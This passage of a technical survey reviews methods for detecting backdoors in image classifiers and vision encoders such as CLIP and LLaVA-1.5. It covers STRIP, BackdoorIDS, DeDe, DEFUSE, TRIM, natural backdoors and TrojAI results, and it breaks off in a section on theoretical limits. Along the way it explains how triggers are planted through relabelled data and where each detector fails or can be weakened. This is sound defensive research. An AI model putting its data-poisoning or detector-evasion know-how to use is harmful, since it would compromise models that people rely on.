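The early methods alter the image and check whether the prediction stays suspiciously stable. *STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) blends the incoming image with many clean ones, one at a time, and runs the model on each blend. In the paper's example, a small square makes a classifier read any digit as a 7. Blending a clean 8 with other digits gave varied predictions, but when the 8 carried the square, every prediction was 7.

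STRIP measures this variation as entropy, which is low when the model keeps giving the same confident answer. It flags images whose entropy is below a threshold. Gao and colleagues set the threshold to flag 1% of clean images, and STRIP then missed fewer than 1% of triggered ones overall. Trigger size made little difference, unlike in trigger inversion.

On a service that receives a million clean images a day, a false positive rate of 1% produces 10,000 false alarms. A person who spent ten seconds on each would need about 28 hours to review them, and might not recognise a faint trigger. If 100 triggered images arrived on the same day and STRIP caught them all, only about one alarm in a hundred would be real.

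The 1% also applies only to images like the held-out clean ones that the defender used to set the threshold. A harmless image whose bold content still dominates after blending will have low entropy, and a new camera or kind of subject could make such images more common.

STRIP relies on the trigger working on any image and surviving blending. In *SCALE-UP*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2023) tested STRIP on six attacks against CIFAR-10 classifiers. Its AUC for separating triggered from clean images was 0.99 with the BadNets patch, but 0.48 with WaNet's warp and 0.50 with a trigger that differs from image to image.

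SCALE-UP, their own method, brightens the image instead. It multiplies all the pixel values by each number in a set $S$, such as 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11, and caps the results at the maximum. If $C$ is the classifier, the score is the share of brightened copies that keep the original label:

$$\mathrm{SPC}(x) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{n \in S} \mathbf{1}\big[C(n \cdot x) = C(x)\big] .$$

Brightening an image makes a backdoored model's prediction less stable if the image is clean, but has little effect if the image contains the trigger. SCALE-UP scores how stable the prediction is under brightening and flags the image if the score is above a threshold. It needs only the predicted labels, whereas STRIP also needs the probabilities.

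Brightening leaves some harmless images unchanged. In a picture with only pure black and pure white pixels, black stays at zero and white is already at the maximum, so every copy is identical to the original and the score is 1. Scanned text and line drawings come close to this. Guo and colleagues also found that clean images of some classes keep their labels more often than those of others. If the defender has a few clean images from each class, SCALE-UP can adjust the score for the predicted class, but this won't help with an image that is unusual for its class.

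### BackdoorIDS: covering the image patch by patch

STRIP and SCALE-UP rely on predicted classes, which an encoder doesn't produce. BackdoorIDS instead checks the stability of the encoder's features. Huang and colleagues based it on what they saw in attention maps, which show the parts of an image that most influence the encoder's output.

In a triggered image, nearly all the model's attention goes to the trigger, even when the trigger is a faint pattern over the whole picture. Covering other parts of the image then hardly changes the features. Once enough of the trigger is covered, it stops working, attention returns to the ordinary content and the features change abruptly. In a clean image, attention is more spread out and the features change gradually as more of the image is covered.

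The attention maps explain the method, but the detector doesn't use them. It works as follows:

1. It divides the image into a 16 × 16 grid and covers the 256 patches one at a time in random order, keeping a copy after each step.
2. It passes the first three quarters of these copies through the encoder. It drops the rest because even a clean image's features change abruptly when almost nothing is left to see.
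3. It takes the first $k = 5$ feature vectors $e_1, \dots, e_k$ and computes their average cosine distance,

$$\tilde{P} = \frac{1}{k(k-1)}\sum_{i \ne j}\big(1 - \cos(e_i, e_j)\big) .$$

4. It groups all the feature vectors with DBSCAN, a clustering method that links points lying within a given radius of each other. The radius is $s\tilde{P}$, where $s$ is a scaling factor.
5. It flags the image if the result is more than one cluster.

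In an invented example with $s = 5$, the first five vectors of a triggered image are 0.001 apart on average, so the radius is 0.005. When the trigger stops working, the features move by 0.2, which is more than the radius, so DBSCAN separates the vectors before the move from those after it. A clean image's first five vectors are 0.01 apart on average, so the radius is 0.05. If each later step is smaller than that, all the vectors end up in one cluster.

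BackdoorIDS needs no training and no images besides the one under test, but it does need a value for $s$. Huang and colleagues chose 5 for small encoders trained from scratch and 50 for CLIP and for LLaVA-1.5, a model that describes images in words using CLIP's image encoder. A defender with another kind of encoder would have to choose a suitable value.

They tested it on sets of images in which 5% had a trigger. For comparison, they ran PatchProcessing, which removes and shuffles patches and counts how often the predicted label changes:

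| Attack and encoder | BackdoorIDS: triggered / clean images flagged | PatchProcessing: triggered / clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder, ResNet-18 | 95.8% / 17.4% | 84.3% / 22.7% |
| DRUPE, ResNet-34 | 82.8% / 19.2% | 74.7% / 25.1% |
| BadCLIP, CLIP with ResNet-50 | 93.1% / 28.4% | 63.1% / 31.8% |
| BadCLIP, CLIP with vision transformer | 95.8% / 25.8% | 83.0% / 26.8% |
| BadVision, LLaVA-1.5 | 97.0% / 23.8% | 41.0% / 27.5% |

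BackdoorIDS caught most of the triggered images, including those with BadVision's faint whole-image pattern. About half of the DRUPE images it missed didn't activate the backdoor.

The false positive rates are far too high for most uses. A million clean images would produce between 174,000 and 284,000 false alarms. In the test on CLIP's vision transformer, BackdoorIDS flagged about 2,400 triggered images and 12,200 clean ones, so only one alarm in six was real even though 5% of the images had a trigger. If the system rejected every flagged image, its accuracy on clean images would fall from 61.4% to 46.9%.

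Using a coarser grid, with 8 × 8 patches, reduced the false positive rate for the vision transformer from 25.8% to 6.7%, but it also reduced the detection rate from 95.8% to 86.4%. Larger patches seem to make the features of clean images change more evenly relative to the first few steps. This setting is probably better than the default for most deployments, though it would still produce 67,000 false alarms per million clean images.

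BackdoorIDS could mistakenly flag several kinds of clean image. Adding noise to the images raised the false positive rate on the small BadEncoder encoder, so a poor camera may cause more false alarms. A photograph of one small object might also produce a sudden jump when the mask covers that object. DBSCAN gives isolated points a separate label, and if BackdoorIDS counts that label as a cluster, a single stray vector is enough to flag a clean image.

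The check took only 0.03 seconds per image on the small encoders and 0.2 seconds on CLIP, because the graphics card processes the masked copies in parallel. On LLaVA-1.5 it took 3.2 seconds, adding about a third to the 9.9 seconds the model needed to produce a caption.

### DeDe: rebuilding the image from its features

Another way to check an image is to rebuild it from the encoder's features. If a trigger gives a cat the features of an airplane, the rebuilt picture should look more like an airplane than a cat. *DeDe* (Hou, Li and Yao, 2024) trains a decoder to do this for the suspect encoder.

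Features contain too little detail to recover an image exactly, so DeDe also shows the decoder a few random patches of the original. During training it usually hides 90% of the image. At test time it hides 99%, which forces the decoder to rely on the features and usually hides most of the trigger. If $f$ is the suspect encoder, $M \odot x$ the visible part of the image, $h_e$ a small network that encodes it and $h_d$ the decoder, the score is

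$$\ell(x) = \big\lVert x - h_d\big(f(x),\, h_e(M \odot x)\big)\big\rVert_2^2 .$$

DeDe flags the image if this error is more than 1.5 times the average error in training. The training images need no labels and can come from a public dataset. Hou and colleagues also allow for a training set in which up to 1% of the images carry the trigger. Each new encoder needs its own decoder, and training one took about 71 minutes on one graphics card with 50,000 small images.

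DeDe was tested against five attacks, on sets of 10,000 images of which 1% contained a trigger. It caught between 84% and 100% of the triggered images and wrongly flagged between 0% and 19% of the clean ones. Against the BadEncoder attack, it caught 92 of the 100 triggered images and wrongly flagged about 820 of the 9,900 clean ones.

In a second test, half of the images were triggered. For each attack, the share of triggered images DeDe missed almost exactly matched the share of clean images it flagged. Both were 6.9% for BadEncoder and 12.8% for the frequency-based attack CTRL. This would be expected if the reported rates came from a threshold that balanced the two errors rather than from the 1.5 rule. A defender couldn't find that threshold without labelled triggered images, so the AUCs, between 0.91 and 1.0, are a better guide to DeDe's performance in this test.

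DeDe did much worse when Huang and colleagues tested it with a decoder trained on STL-10. It caught 89% of BadEncoder's triggered images but only 55% of BadCLIP's on the vision transformer, and it flagged 19% to 30% of clean images. On BadVision, it flagged clean images about four times as often as triggered ones (30% against 7%).

### DEFUSE: comparing meaning instead of pixels

*DEFUSE* (Chen, Gui and colleagues, 2026) also generates an image from the suspect encoder's features, but checks only whether it shows the same kind of thing as the input. An encoder may record that a picture shows a dog on grass without recording where each blade of grass is. A good reconstruction can therefore differ greatly from the input in its pixels, and a pixel comparison would wrongly flag it.

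DEFUSE starts from Stable Diffusion XL, a public model that generates images from text prompts. It replaces the text with the suspect encoder's features, which a new linear layer converts into four prompt vectors. The defender trains this layer and most of the parts of the generator that take the prompt as input, leaving the suspect encoder unchanged. Chen and colleagues trained for one pass over images from 900 ImageNet classes, separate from the 100 classes they used to attack and test the ResNet encoders.

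To check an image $x$, DEFUSE computes its features, generates a new image $\hat{x}$ from them, and passes both images through a reference encoder $\phi$, by default DINOv2. The score is

$$s(x) = \cos\big(\phi(x),\, \phi(\hat{x})\big) ,$$

and DEFUSE flags the image if this is below a threshold, 0.1 by default. The generator has learned what photographs look like, so it usually produces a recognisable picture, and the encoder's features determine the subject. If a trigger has given a dog the features of a banana, the generated image should show a banana, and DINOv2 should give it very different features from the original. The defender does have to trust DINOv2 and the generator.

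How well detection works depends heavily on the choice of comparison. With DINOv2, the AUC was 0.997 for a patch backdoor in CLIP and 0.93 for BadEncoder. When Chen and colleagues compared the pixels of the same images instead, the AUC fell to 0.74 and 0.69, respectively.

The evaluation covered seven attacks and reported recall (the share of triggered images caught) and precision (the share of alarms that were real). The false positive rates in the table are calculated from recall and precision, assuming that half of the test images had triggers, as the results suggest. The last two columns give average precision, where chance would be 0.5.

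| Attack | Triggered images caught | Clean images flagged (implied) | Average precision, DEFUSE | Average precision, DeDe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSLBKD | 85.2% | 20% | 0.81 | 0.52 |
| CTRL | 75.5% | 23% | 0.84 | 0.46 |
| BLTO | 86.8% | 20% | 0.88 | 0.52 |
| CLIP Backdoor | 98.0% | 8% | 0.96 | 0.59 |
| BadEncoder | 93.4% | 17% | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| DRUPE | 80.2% | 14% | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| BadCLIP | 92.2% | 19% | 0.90 | 0.52 |

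DEFUSE handles a wide range of attacks, but it flags about as many clean images as BackdoorIDS. The two methods were tested on different images and backdoored models, so the results don't establish which is better.

DeDe's results here are close to chance for most attacks. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the larger images in their test, 224 × 224 pixels. Image size can't be the whole explanation, because Hou and colleagues used images of that size in their CLIP tests and reported AUCs of 1.0 and 0.93. A second explanation is that the decoder copies too much from the visible patches and makes too little use of the features. In an experiment on traffic signs, shrinking the trigger to 4 pixels lowered DeDe's AUC to 0.82, though the backdoor still worked 96% of the time. Both unfavourable comparisons come from teams with a competing detector, but both teams found DeDe less reliable than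 its original results suggest.

DEFUSE also had trouble when triggers were rare. With 1% of the images triggered, each method could remove up to 10% of the data, so removing images at random would catch about 10% of the triggered ones. DEFUSE caught 93% for the patch backdoor in CLIP and 73% for BadCLIP, but only 44% for SSLBKD and 39% for BadEncoder. DeDe caught between 9% and 16%. Training a second classifier to recognise poisoned images, using 10,000 clean ones, raised DEFUSE's figures to at least 99.8%. This classifier is useful for cleaning a stored dataset, but it probably can't protect against the first triggered image because it needs suspicious examples to learn from.

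To find out which harmless images are likely to be flagged by mistake, Chen and colleagues ranked 150,000 ordinary web images by how similar each was to its reconstruction. The lowest scores tended to go to crowded scenes and to pictures with several objects, no clear subject or text. When they ranked the images by pixel error, which is closer to DeDe's test, the images with the largest errors had strong contrasts, busy textures, text or logos. Adding a trigger lowered the similarity of difficult images still further, but a clean image already below the threshold would still be flagged.

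With a generator fine-tuned only on ImageNet, DEFUSE had mixed results on images from other fields. It flagged 17% of clean chest X-rays, 8% of clean skin-lesion photographs, and 2% and 10% of clean images in two aerial collections. The best threshold also varied between datasets. Chen and colleagues suggest estimating it from the typical similarity score, which accounted for 67% of the variation.

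An attacker who knows about the check can weaken it, and in one test of such an attack the AUC fell to 0.78. DEFUSE also needs a lot of computation, because it generates a picture for every image it checks. Twenty generator steps were enough for the best accuracy, but each step is a pass through a large network, and each new suspect encoder requires another round of fine-tuning.

### TRIM: erasing one region at a time

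Someone who rents a model over the internet may see only its predicted labels. *Beyond Small Patches* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) presents TRIM, a method designed for this case. TRIM tries to find the part of the image that causes the wrong prediction, erase it and recover the correct label.

TRIM uses a public segmentation model to divide the image into regions. It ignores any region that covers more than 25% of the image, since that is probably the main object or the background. It then erases the other regions one at a time, filling each gap with plausible content, and sends each altered image to the classifier. If the label changes, TRIM marks the region as suspicious. Finally, it erases all the marked regions from the original image at once and uses the classifier's label for the result.

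The triggers in these tests are more varied than the usual patch:

| Trigger and dataset | Attack success before | Attack success after | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate patches, CIFAR-10 | 91.6% | 3.5% | 5.2% |
| Pattern split into several parts, CIFAR-10 | 88.2% | 2.0% | 2.9% |
| Different pattern for each image, CIFAR-10 | 98.1% | 16.3% | 5.1% |
| Semantic trigger, ten ImageNet classes | 91.6% | 5.1% | 6.2% |

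TRIM also reduced the success rate of a blended trigger on CIFAR-10 from 100% to 6.1%. This is surprising because a pattern that covers the whole image doesn't form a region of its own. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's explanation for the split pattern may apply here too: erasing a few regions weakens the pattern enough to change the label.

The tests with larger patches covered a limited range of sizes. TRIM remained just as effective when the patch grew from 3 × 3 to 7 × 7 pixels, with average attack success falling to 1.1%, but a 7 × 7 patch covers less than 5% of a CIFAR-10 image. TRIM wouldn't test a patch that covered more than 25% of the image and formed a single region, because the rule that protects the main object would apply to it.

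The same rule doesn't protect a harmless image whose subject is small. If a bird takes up 5% of a picture of the sky, erasing it will probably change the label, so TRIM may treat the bird as a trigger and remove it. TRIM doesn't reject flagged images, and the classifier may still get an altered image right, but its accuracy on clean images fell from 97.0% to 87.8% for a physical-style patch on traffic signs. In a test on ImageNet photographs, increasing the proportion of regions that TRIM could erase from 15% to 50% lowered clean accuracy from 78.5% to 38.2%.

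To save time, TRIM stores the regions it has tested and reuses the result when a similar region appears. After 1,000 images, it needed to test only 10% of the regions in CIFAR-10 images and 28% of those in ImageNet images. But reusing results can also repeat mistakes. If TRIM marks a harmless logo as a trigger, for example, it may keep erasing similar logos from later images without testing them.

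TRIM may also miss both triggers in an image if either is enough to produce the attacker's label, because erasing one at a time doesn't change the prediction. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy acknowledge that it can miss triggers that don't change the prediction individually.

On ImageNet photographs, the full version of TRIM takes about seven seconds per image, mostly because it uses a diffusion model to fill the gaps. At that speed, checking a million images a day would require about 81 graphics cards running continuously. Simpler tools for segmentation and filling take about 0.02 seconds per operation, but the fill is less realistic, so erasing a harmless region may be more likely to change the label.

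## Ordinary image features as triggers, and backdoor-like flaws in clean models

Natural backdoors are working triggers in models that nobody has tampered with. Unlike the chance false alarms of the anomaly index, they let anyone change the model's answer by adding the trigger to an image.

*EX-RAY* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) describes a backdoor-like flaw in a clean ImageNet classifier. The classifier labelled 78% of hummingbird photographs as juncos, another kind of bird, when a patch of 25 × 25 pixels was added to the corner of each photograph. Enlarged, the patch shows something like a junco's eyes and beak. The classifier needs these features to recognise real juncos, so it would be hard to remove the flaw without making the classifier less accurate.

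### Searching clean models for attackers' triggers

In *Exploring Inherent Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Cheng and colleagues (2024) searched for natural backdoors in 54 normally trained models, 40 for images and 14 for text. Half of the image models were ImageNet classifiers from the official site of the machine-learning library PyTorch, and half were CIFAR-10 classifiers from popular public repositories. For each of 11 known attacks on image models, they looked for a trigger of the same form that already worked on these models.

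The search generalises trigger inversion. Let $g_\theta$ be a way of altering an image, with adjustable parameters $\theta$, and let $d$ measure the size of the alteration. In simplified form, the search solves

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\,\ell\big(y_t, f(g_\theta(x))\big) + \lambda\Big(\frac{d(g_\theta(x),\,x)}{\delta}\Big)^{b}\,\Big], \qquad b > 1 .$$

The first term has the same role as in Neural Cleanse, with $y_t$ as the target class. The second rises steeply as the alteration approaches the limit $\delta$. For a patch, $d$ counts changed pixels, while for a colour filter it compares features that describe the image's style. Tao and colleagues accepted a trigger only if it was no larger than the planted trigger of the same kind.

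These are the average success rates in the 20 clean CIFAR-10 models:

| Form of trigger | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Half of another image | Over 99.9% |
| Faint pattern produced by a network | 95.5% |
| Change of style, as if at sunrise | 89.8% |
| Patch | 88.3% |
| Blended pattern | 86.4% |
| Patch that varies with the image | 83.6% |
| Reflection | 79.7% |
| Faint stripes | 68.7% |
| Colour filter | 68.0% |
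| Input-aware pattern | 57.7% |
| Warp | 31.5% |

The rates somewhat overstate the attacker's success. Tao and colleagues tried five or six target classes for each model and reported the highest rate. They also seem to have counted correct answers on images of the target class as successes, so a trigger that did nothing would score about 10%. The first row is the least convincing because their definition requires that a person would still classify the image as before, which is doubtful when half of the picture shows something else.

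Natural patches are harder to dismiss. In one ImageNet classifier, a natural patch covering less than 1% of the image made the model assign 93.8% of the 50,000 validation images to a single class. The patch had about a fifth of the area of the planted trigger that Tao and colleagues used for comparison.

They found 315 natural backdoors in total and at least one in every model. The total depends on how many forms and target classes they tried, so it doesn't measure how common such flaws are. Existing scanners found far fewer, all of them patches: 24 with Neural Cleanse, 53 with ABS and 65 with Pixel.

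Natural triggers are also hard to detect in individual images. STRIP relies on a triggered image keeping its label when blended with other pictures. On 16 of the 20 ImageNet models tested, it missed at least 20% of the images with a natural patch. Tao and colleagues explain that these triggers consist of features the model normally uses, so blending in ordinary images interferes with them.

### Where natural backdoors come from

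Tao and colleagues consider the training data the main cause of backdoor-like flaws in clean models. Triggers they optimised on three CIFAR-10 models also worked on models with other architectures, mostly more than 70% of the time. They then trained three models, each on a random 80% of the same training data. Triggers found in one model worked on the other two between 81% and 96% of the time. All these triggers consisted mainly of blue pixels, which suggests that the models had learned the same superficial association between colour and class.

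This is good evidence that similar training sets produce similar flaws, but two random 80% samples share about 80% of their images. Models trained on entirely different photographs of the same ten classes would be a stronger test.

Some triggers depend more on the model's architecture than others. In one experiment, a trigger found in a vision transformer looked like part of the target class. It worked on 80% of images with that model and 72% with a ResNet-50. Triggers found in the ResNet-50 looked like random pixels and rarely worked on the transformer.

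Training settings had less effect. Smaller batches reduced success rates by around 20%, while the number of epochs, learning rate and weight decay made little difference. However, Tao and colleagues tested the retrained models with triggers found in other models. A lower success rate therefore shows only that the old triggers transferred less well, and a new search might have found others that worked just as well.

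Adversarial training, which trains a model on images with small changes chosen to cause as much error as possible, gave only partial protection. Natural patches still worked more than 70% of the time on mildly robust ImageNet models. On the most robust model, the search had to exceed the size limit, but that model was only 56% accurate on clean images, compared with 76% for a normal one.

Retraining a CIFAR-10 model on natural patches cut the patches' success rate from 95% to 27% and lowered accuracy by only two points. But triggers made from half of another image still worked every time.

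### Natural flaws and false positives in TrojAI

Liu and colleagues show how a natural backdoor misled detectors in the August 2020 round of TrojAI. Two of the traffic signs that one clean model was trained to classify were blue octagons that differed only in a small symbol at the centre. ABS found a trigger that resembled the symbol on the target sign. Both ABS and Neural Cleanse reported the model as backdoored.

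A size limit on triggers doesn't solve the problem. The planted polygons in that round covered between 85 and 3,200 pixels, so a detector had to search for triggers of up to 3,200 pixels to find them all. When Liu and colleagues ran ABS with that limit, it flagged more than 400 of the 552 clean training models.

EX-RAY instead checks whether a candidate trigger consists of features that normally separate the source and target classes. It takes images from both classes and looks for the smallest set of neurons whose activations, when swapped between the two groups, swap the model's predictions in both directions. It then repeats the search, comparing source images with and without the trigger. If the two sets of neurons largely overlap, EX-RAY discards the trigger as natural.

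Across three TrojAI rounds, EX-RAY removed 78–100% of ABS's false positives and raised overall accuracy by 17–41%. It also increased false negatives by up to 30% because it discarded some planted triggers, which can happen to resemble the target class.

Reese and colleagues approached the problem from the detectors' mistakes. They use the term "natural vulnerability" because "trojan" implies intent. Their candidates were clean test models that at least half of the teams misjudged, counting each team's best submission. These are the numbers for the vision rounds:

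| Round | Candidates | Clean test models |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification, June 2020 | 7 | 50 |
| Image classification, August 2020 | 2 | 72 |
| Image classification, December 2020 | 11 | 144 |
| Image classification, February 2021 | 6 | 144 |
| Object detection, August 2022 | 8 | 72 |
| Image classification, September 2022 | 1 | 108 |

Liu and colleagues estimated that up to 40% of the clean training models for August 2020 had natural backdoors that were hard to tell from planted ones. The two figures don't necessarily conflict, because a model can have a natural backdoor without misleading half of the teams, especially if they filter their results as EX-RAY does.

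Reese and colleagues also compared the candidates' training settings with those of randomly chosen groups of clean models. In the February 2021 comparison, the candidates tended to have had stronger adversarial training. That comparison involved only six candidates, and testing many settings at a 5% threshold will produce some chance findings. Many other clean models had the same settings and caused no trouble. Reese and colleagues say they haven't established a causal link.

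They next tried to create natural triggers in the September 2022 image classifiers. For each model, they optimised patches from five random starts to make it consistently misclassify images from one class. The smallest patches placed on the traffic sign covered 5–15% of it, like the polygons that attackers had used in that round.

Success rates were broadly similar in clean and backdoored models, except that some small patches on signs worked more than 80% of the time in backdoored ones. Where the source class had a planted trigger, 73% of these patches sent images to the attacker's target. The optimiser had mostly rediscovered the planted trigger. Apart from such cases, no small patch on a sign seems to have worked more than 80% of the time, whereas the planted triggers almost always worked.

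Reese and colleagues conclude that natural flaws didn't appear to distort the programme's scores. That is reasonable for this round, but most teams had misjudged only one of its 108 clean models, so there were hardly any false positives for the patches to explain. The experiment would have been more informative on the June or December 2020 models.

Natural flaws can also depend on properties of the whole scene. Reese and colleagues fine-tuned a vision transformer to classify buildings and other sites in satellite images, then checked whether its error rate for each class varied with season, time of day, cloud cover or location. For military facilities, the error rate between 8 and 9 in the morning differed from the rate at other times by 14.3 standard errors.

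They had tried many time windows and kept the most extreme result, though a difference this large is unlikely to be pure chance. It is less certain that the time of day caused it. The calculation assumes the attributes are independent, but photographs taken at that hour may come mostly from one region with distinctive buildings.

### Triggers that are part of the scene

Reese and colleagues describe how someone could exploit such a flaw. A model trained on aerial images may learn to associate soccer fields with schools because few of the military bases in its training data have one. Someone could then disguise a base by building a soccer field on it, and the field would act as a semantic trigger.

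An attacker can also plant such a trigger deliberately. *DeBackdoor* (2025) gives the example of a model that misclassifies a ram in a green meadow but recognises rams everywhere else. *Natural Backdoor Datasets* (Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2022) shows that public photo collections already contain pairs of objects suitable for this. For instance, relabelling photographs of tables with pencils on them as "chair" would make the pencil a trigger in a model trained on them. "Natural" in the title refers only to the objects, since the backdoors are planted.

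Neural Cleanse searches for one small pattern to add in the same place on every image. Such a pattern can't reproduce the meadow, because each ram has a different outline and leaves a different part of the background visible. If the ram takes up 40% of the picture, the mask has to cover the other 60%. As with large square triggers, a mask of that size probably wouldn't stand out as unusually small.

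The search might still succeed if a small patch of grass is enough to activate the backdoor. But a defender who raises the size limit to allow for whole objects will also find more natural triggers, as ABS did. Checking individual images is no easier. Removing the meadow would remove most of the photograph, and Abbasi and colleagues point out that filtering the input or removing patches often fails against semantic triggers because they look like normal image content.

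Some semantic backdoors don't add anything to a normal image. An attacker might train an animal classifier to label pictures of fruit as horses. The fruit doesn't have to appear next to an animal, so there is no original image to recover by removing a trigger. A detector instead has to find an unexpected kind of image that the model has learned to label as a horse.

### Comparing a suspect model with reference models

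*Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (Berta, Danner and colleagues, 2025) studies this second kind. In its scenario, a consumer-protection authority poses as a customer, asks a company to train a model on a given dataset with a given recipe, and then checks whether the company has added a backdoor. Two training runs without a backdoor can still produce different models, so the authority needs to know how much variation is normal.

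The authority therefore trains its own reference models, usually 14 clean and 14 backdoored. To make each backdoored model, Berta and colleagues added images from an unrelated category to a single class. They avoided the category that a clean model was already most likely to put in that class, because using it would have been close to a natural backdoor.

If $\theta$ is the suspect model and $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_m$ are the clean reference models, its score is the median distance

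$$s(\theta) = \operatorname{median}_i\; d(\theta, \theta_i) .$$

To calculate $d$, the authority runs both models on the same inputs and measures the cosine distance between their logits on each. Berta and colleagues prefer to take the standard deviation of these distances. This presumably works because a backdoored model agrees with clean models on most inputs and disagrees sharply on a few.

The inputs have to reveal that disagreement, and the authority doesn't know what the backdoor responds to. Berta and colleagues therefore generate images by inverting the suspect model. They start with a real training image from class $y$, whose features just before the last layer are $h$, and look for different features that still give the same class:

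$$h^* = \arg\min_{\hat h}\big[\,\gamma \cos(h, \hat h) - p_y(\hat h)\,\big] .$$

Here $p_y$ is the probability of class $y$, and $\gamma = 0.1$ sets how strongly the search avoids the original features. A generator network then produces an image with features close to $h^*$. The authority makes ten images for each class.

Berta and colleagues trained one backdoored model to classify fruit and vegetables as horses, and the images generated for its horse class looked like fruit. Clean models respond very differently to such images, so the suspect model's distance from clean models is large.

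Berta and colleagues score detectors by Youden's J, the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, so guessing scores 0 and perfect separation scores 1. The table compares several kinds of input and also includes K-Arm, a method that searches for small triggers. Imagenette is a set of ten ImageNet classes.

| Inputs or method | CIFAR-10, normal training | CIFAR-10, adversarial training | Imagenette, normal training | Imagenette, adversarial training |
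|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated by inversion | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Ordinary test images | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Adversarially altered test images | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Random noise | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| K-Arm | 0.36 | −0.07 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Requesting adversarially trained models helped most with test images, altered or not, which then separated the two groups perfectly. Berta and colleagues offer no theoretical explanation, but a likely one is that normal training leaves each model sensitive to its own fragile pixel patterns, so even clean models disagree with each other. Adversarial training suppresses many of these patterns, and the differences that remain are more likely to come from the backdoor. Stronger adversarial training isn't always better, since J for test images on Imagenette fell back to 0.86 when the limit on the alterations was raised.

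Inverted inputs gave a J of 0.86 on the adversarially trained models, or 26 correct decisions out of 28. In a mixed test that included backdoors designed to avoid detection, inverted inputs gave 0.68 to 0.72, compared with 0.39 to 0.48 for ordinary test images. Berta and colleagues therefore recommend inversion, even though ordinary images did better in the table.

A perfect score on 28 models leaves considerable uncertainty. Finding no false alarms among 14 clean models is compatible with an actual false positive rate of up to about 19%. Berta and colleagues also tried 100 combinations of inputs, distances and ways of averaging, and the table uses one they chose partly using the same models.

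Later tests on other architectures and datasets had mixed results. Ordinary test images gave a J of 1.00 on vision transformers without adversarial training, but inverted inputs gave only 0.07 on a face-recognition task.

The method is better suited to an authority that can choose the task than to a buyer with a downloaded model. It requires the training data and the training recipe, and takes roughly a hundred times as much computation as training one model. The authority can reuse the reference models as long as the test task stays secret.

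### Whether tampering should matter

Berta and colleagues point out that their detector might also flag a model from a company that saved money by training it for too few epochs. They say this isn't necessarily a flaw, since the customer suffers either way. Someone trying to prove sabotage would see it as a false positive.

Tao and colleagues' definition of a backdoor doesn't depend on who caused it. The model must be accurate on ordinary images, and one kind of alteration must make it classify most images of a class as the target class without changing how a person would classify them. In an earlier version of the study, *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) call natural backdoors "as dangerous as" planted ones and compare them to software vulnerabilities, which need fixing whether a programmer introduced them deliberately or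 by mistake.

Natural backdoors are less convenient for an attacker than planted ones, however. Finding one requires a copy of the model, or of a model similar enough for the trigger to transfer, and the attacker has to use whatever pattern the search returns. Someone who plants a backdoor can choose a trigger that is easy to use and unlikely to attract attention.

Liu and colleagues argue that a detector should distinguish injected backdoors from backdoor-like flaws in clean models. A supplier isn't to blame for the similarity between hummingbirds and juncos, and frequent warnings about such similarities would make a scanner as annoying as a virus checker that flags harmless files. A buyer can use a model with a known ambiguity carefully, or improve its training data, but should reject one that somebody has sabotaged. Tampering is also a reason to distrust the supplier's other models.

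A model may contain no evidence of whether a flaw was deliberate. Suppose its training data lacks photographs of military bases with soccer fields. The model will be the same whether someone removed those photographs on purpose or never collected them. An investigator would need other evidence, such as records of how the supplier assembled the data, to decide whether someone tampered with it.

Several researchers worked on both *EX-RAY* and the studies of natural backdoors, and the two positions can serve different users. Someone deciding whether a model is safe to deploy needs to know about every trigger that works, while someone deciding whether to keep buying from a supplier needs to know whether anyone tampered with the model.

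Whether natural triggers count as backdoors changes a detector's error rates. A hypothetical scanner flags 90 of 100 backdoored models and 20 of 100 clean ones. If only tampering counts, its detection rate is 90% and its false positive rate is 20%. However, 60 of the clean models have natural triggers that work, and the scanner found such a trigger in 15 of the 20 it flagged. If every working trigger counts, those 15 alarms are correct. The false positive rate falls to 5 out of 40, or 12.5%, but the detection rate also falls, to 105 out of 160, or 66%, because the scanner missed the other 45 models with natural triggers.

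TrojAI and most other benchmarks label models by whether somebody tampered with them. EX-RAY discards natural triggers, which improves a detector's results on these benchmarks but hides correct findings from a user who wants to know about every working trigger.

A yes-or-no answer is of little use to that user, since Tao and colleagues found at least one natural backdoor in every model they examined. The detector should report how large each trigger is, which classes it affects and how often it works. The user could then reject a model in which a tiny patch changes almost every answer, and keep one in which the trigger only causes confusion between two similar birds.

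## What theory says can and cannot be detected

Every detector described so far works on some attacks and fails on others. A better detector might catch the attacks that these miss, or some of those attacks might be impossible to detect. Several groups have tried to settle this with proofs, and their answers depend heavily on which attacks they allow.

### Detection as a hypothesis test

Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, treat detection as a problem in statistics. Clean training examples, each an image with its label, come from a distribution $P_0$. An attacker replaces a fraction $\gamma$ of them with examples from another distribution $P_b$, so the poisoned training set consists of $N$ examples from

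$$P_1 = \gamma P_b + (1-\gamma) P_0 .$$

Natural backdoors don't count here, because the two cases differ only in whether someone tampered with the data.

Suppose a fair coin decides whether the model's training set is clean or poisoned. The defender receives the trained model and some extra clean examples, and has to work out which way the coin fell. The probability of a wrong answer is

$$R = \tfrac12 \Pr[\text{alarm} \mid \text{clean}] + \tfrac12 \Pr[\text{no alarm} \mid \text{backdoored}] ,$$

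and guessing gives 0.5. A universal detector has to keep $R$ below some limit $\alpha$ for every permitted pair of $P_0$ and $P_b$.

Pichler and colleagues also consider a defender who has the whole training set and knows $P_0$ exactly. Extra information can't make the best possible detector worse, so if this defender can't succeed, neither can one with only the model and a few clean images.

A defender who knows $P_b$ as well is in a strong position. The lowest possible error is then

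$$\tfrac12 - \tfrac12\,\mathrm{TV}(P_0^N, P_1^N) ,$$

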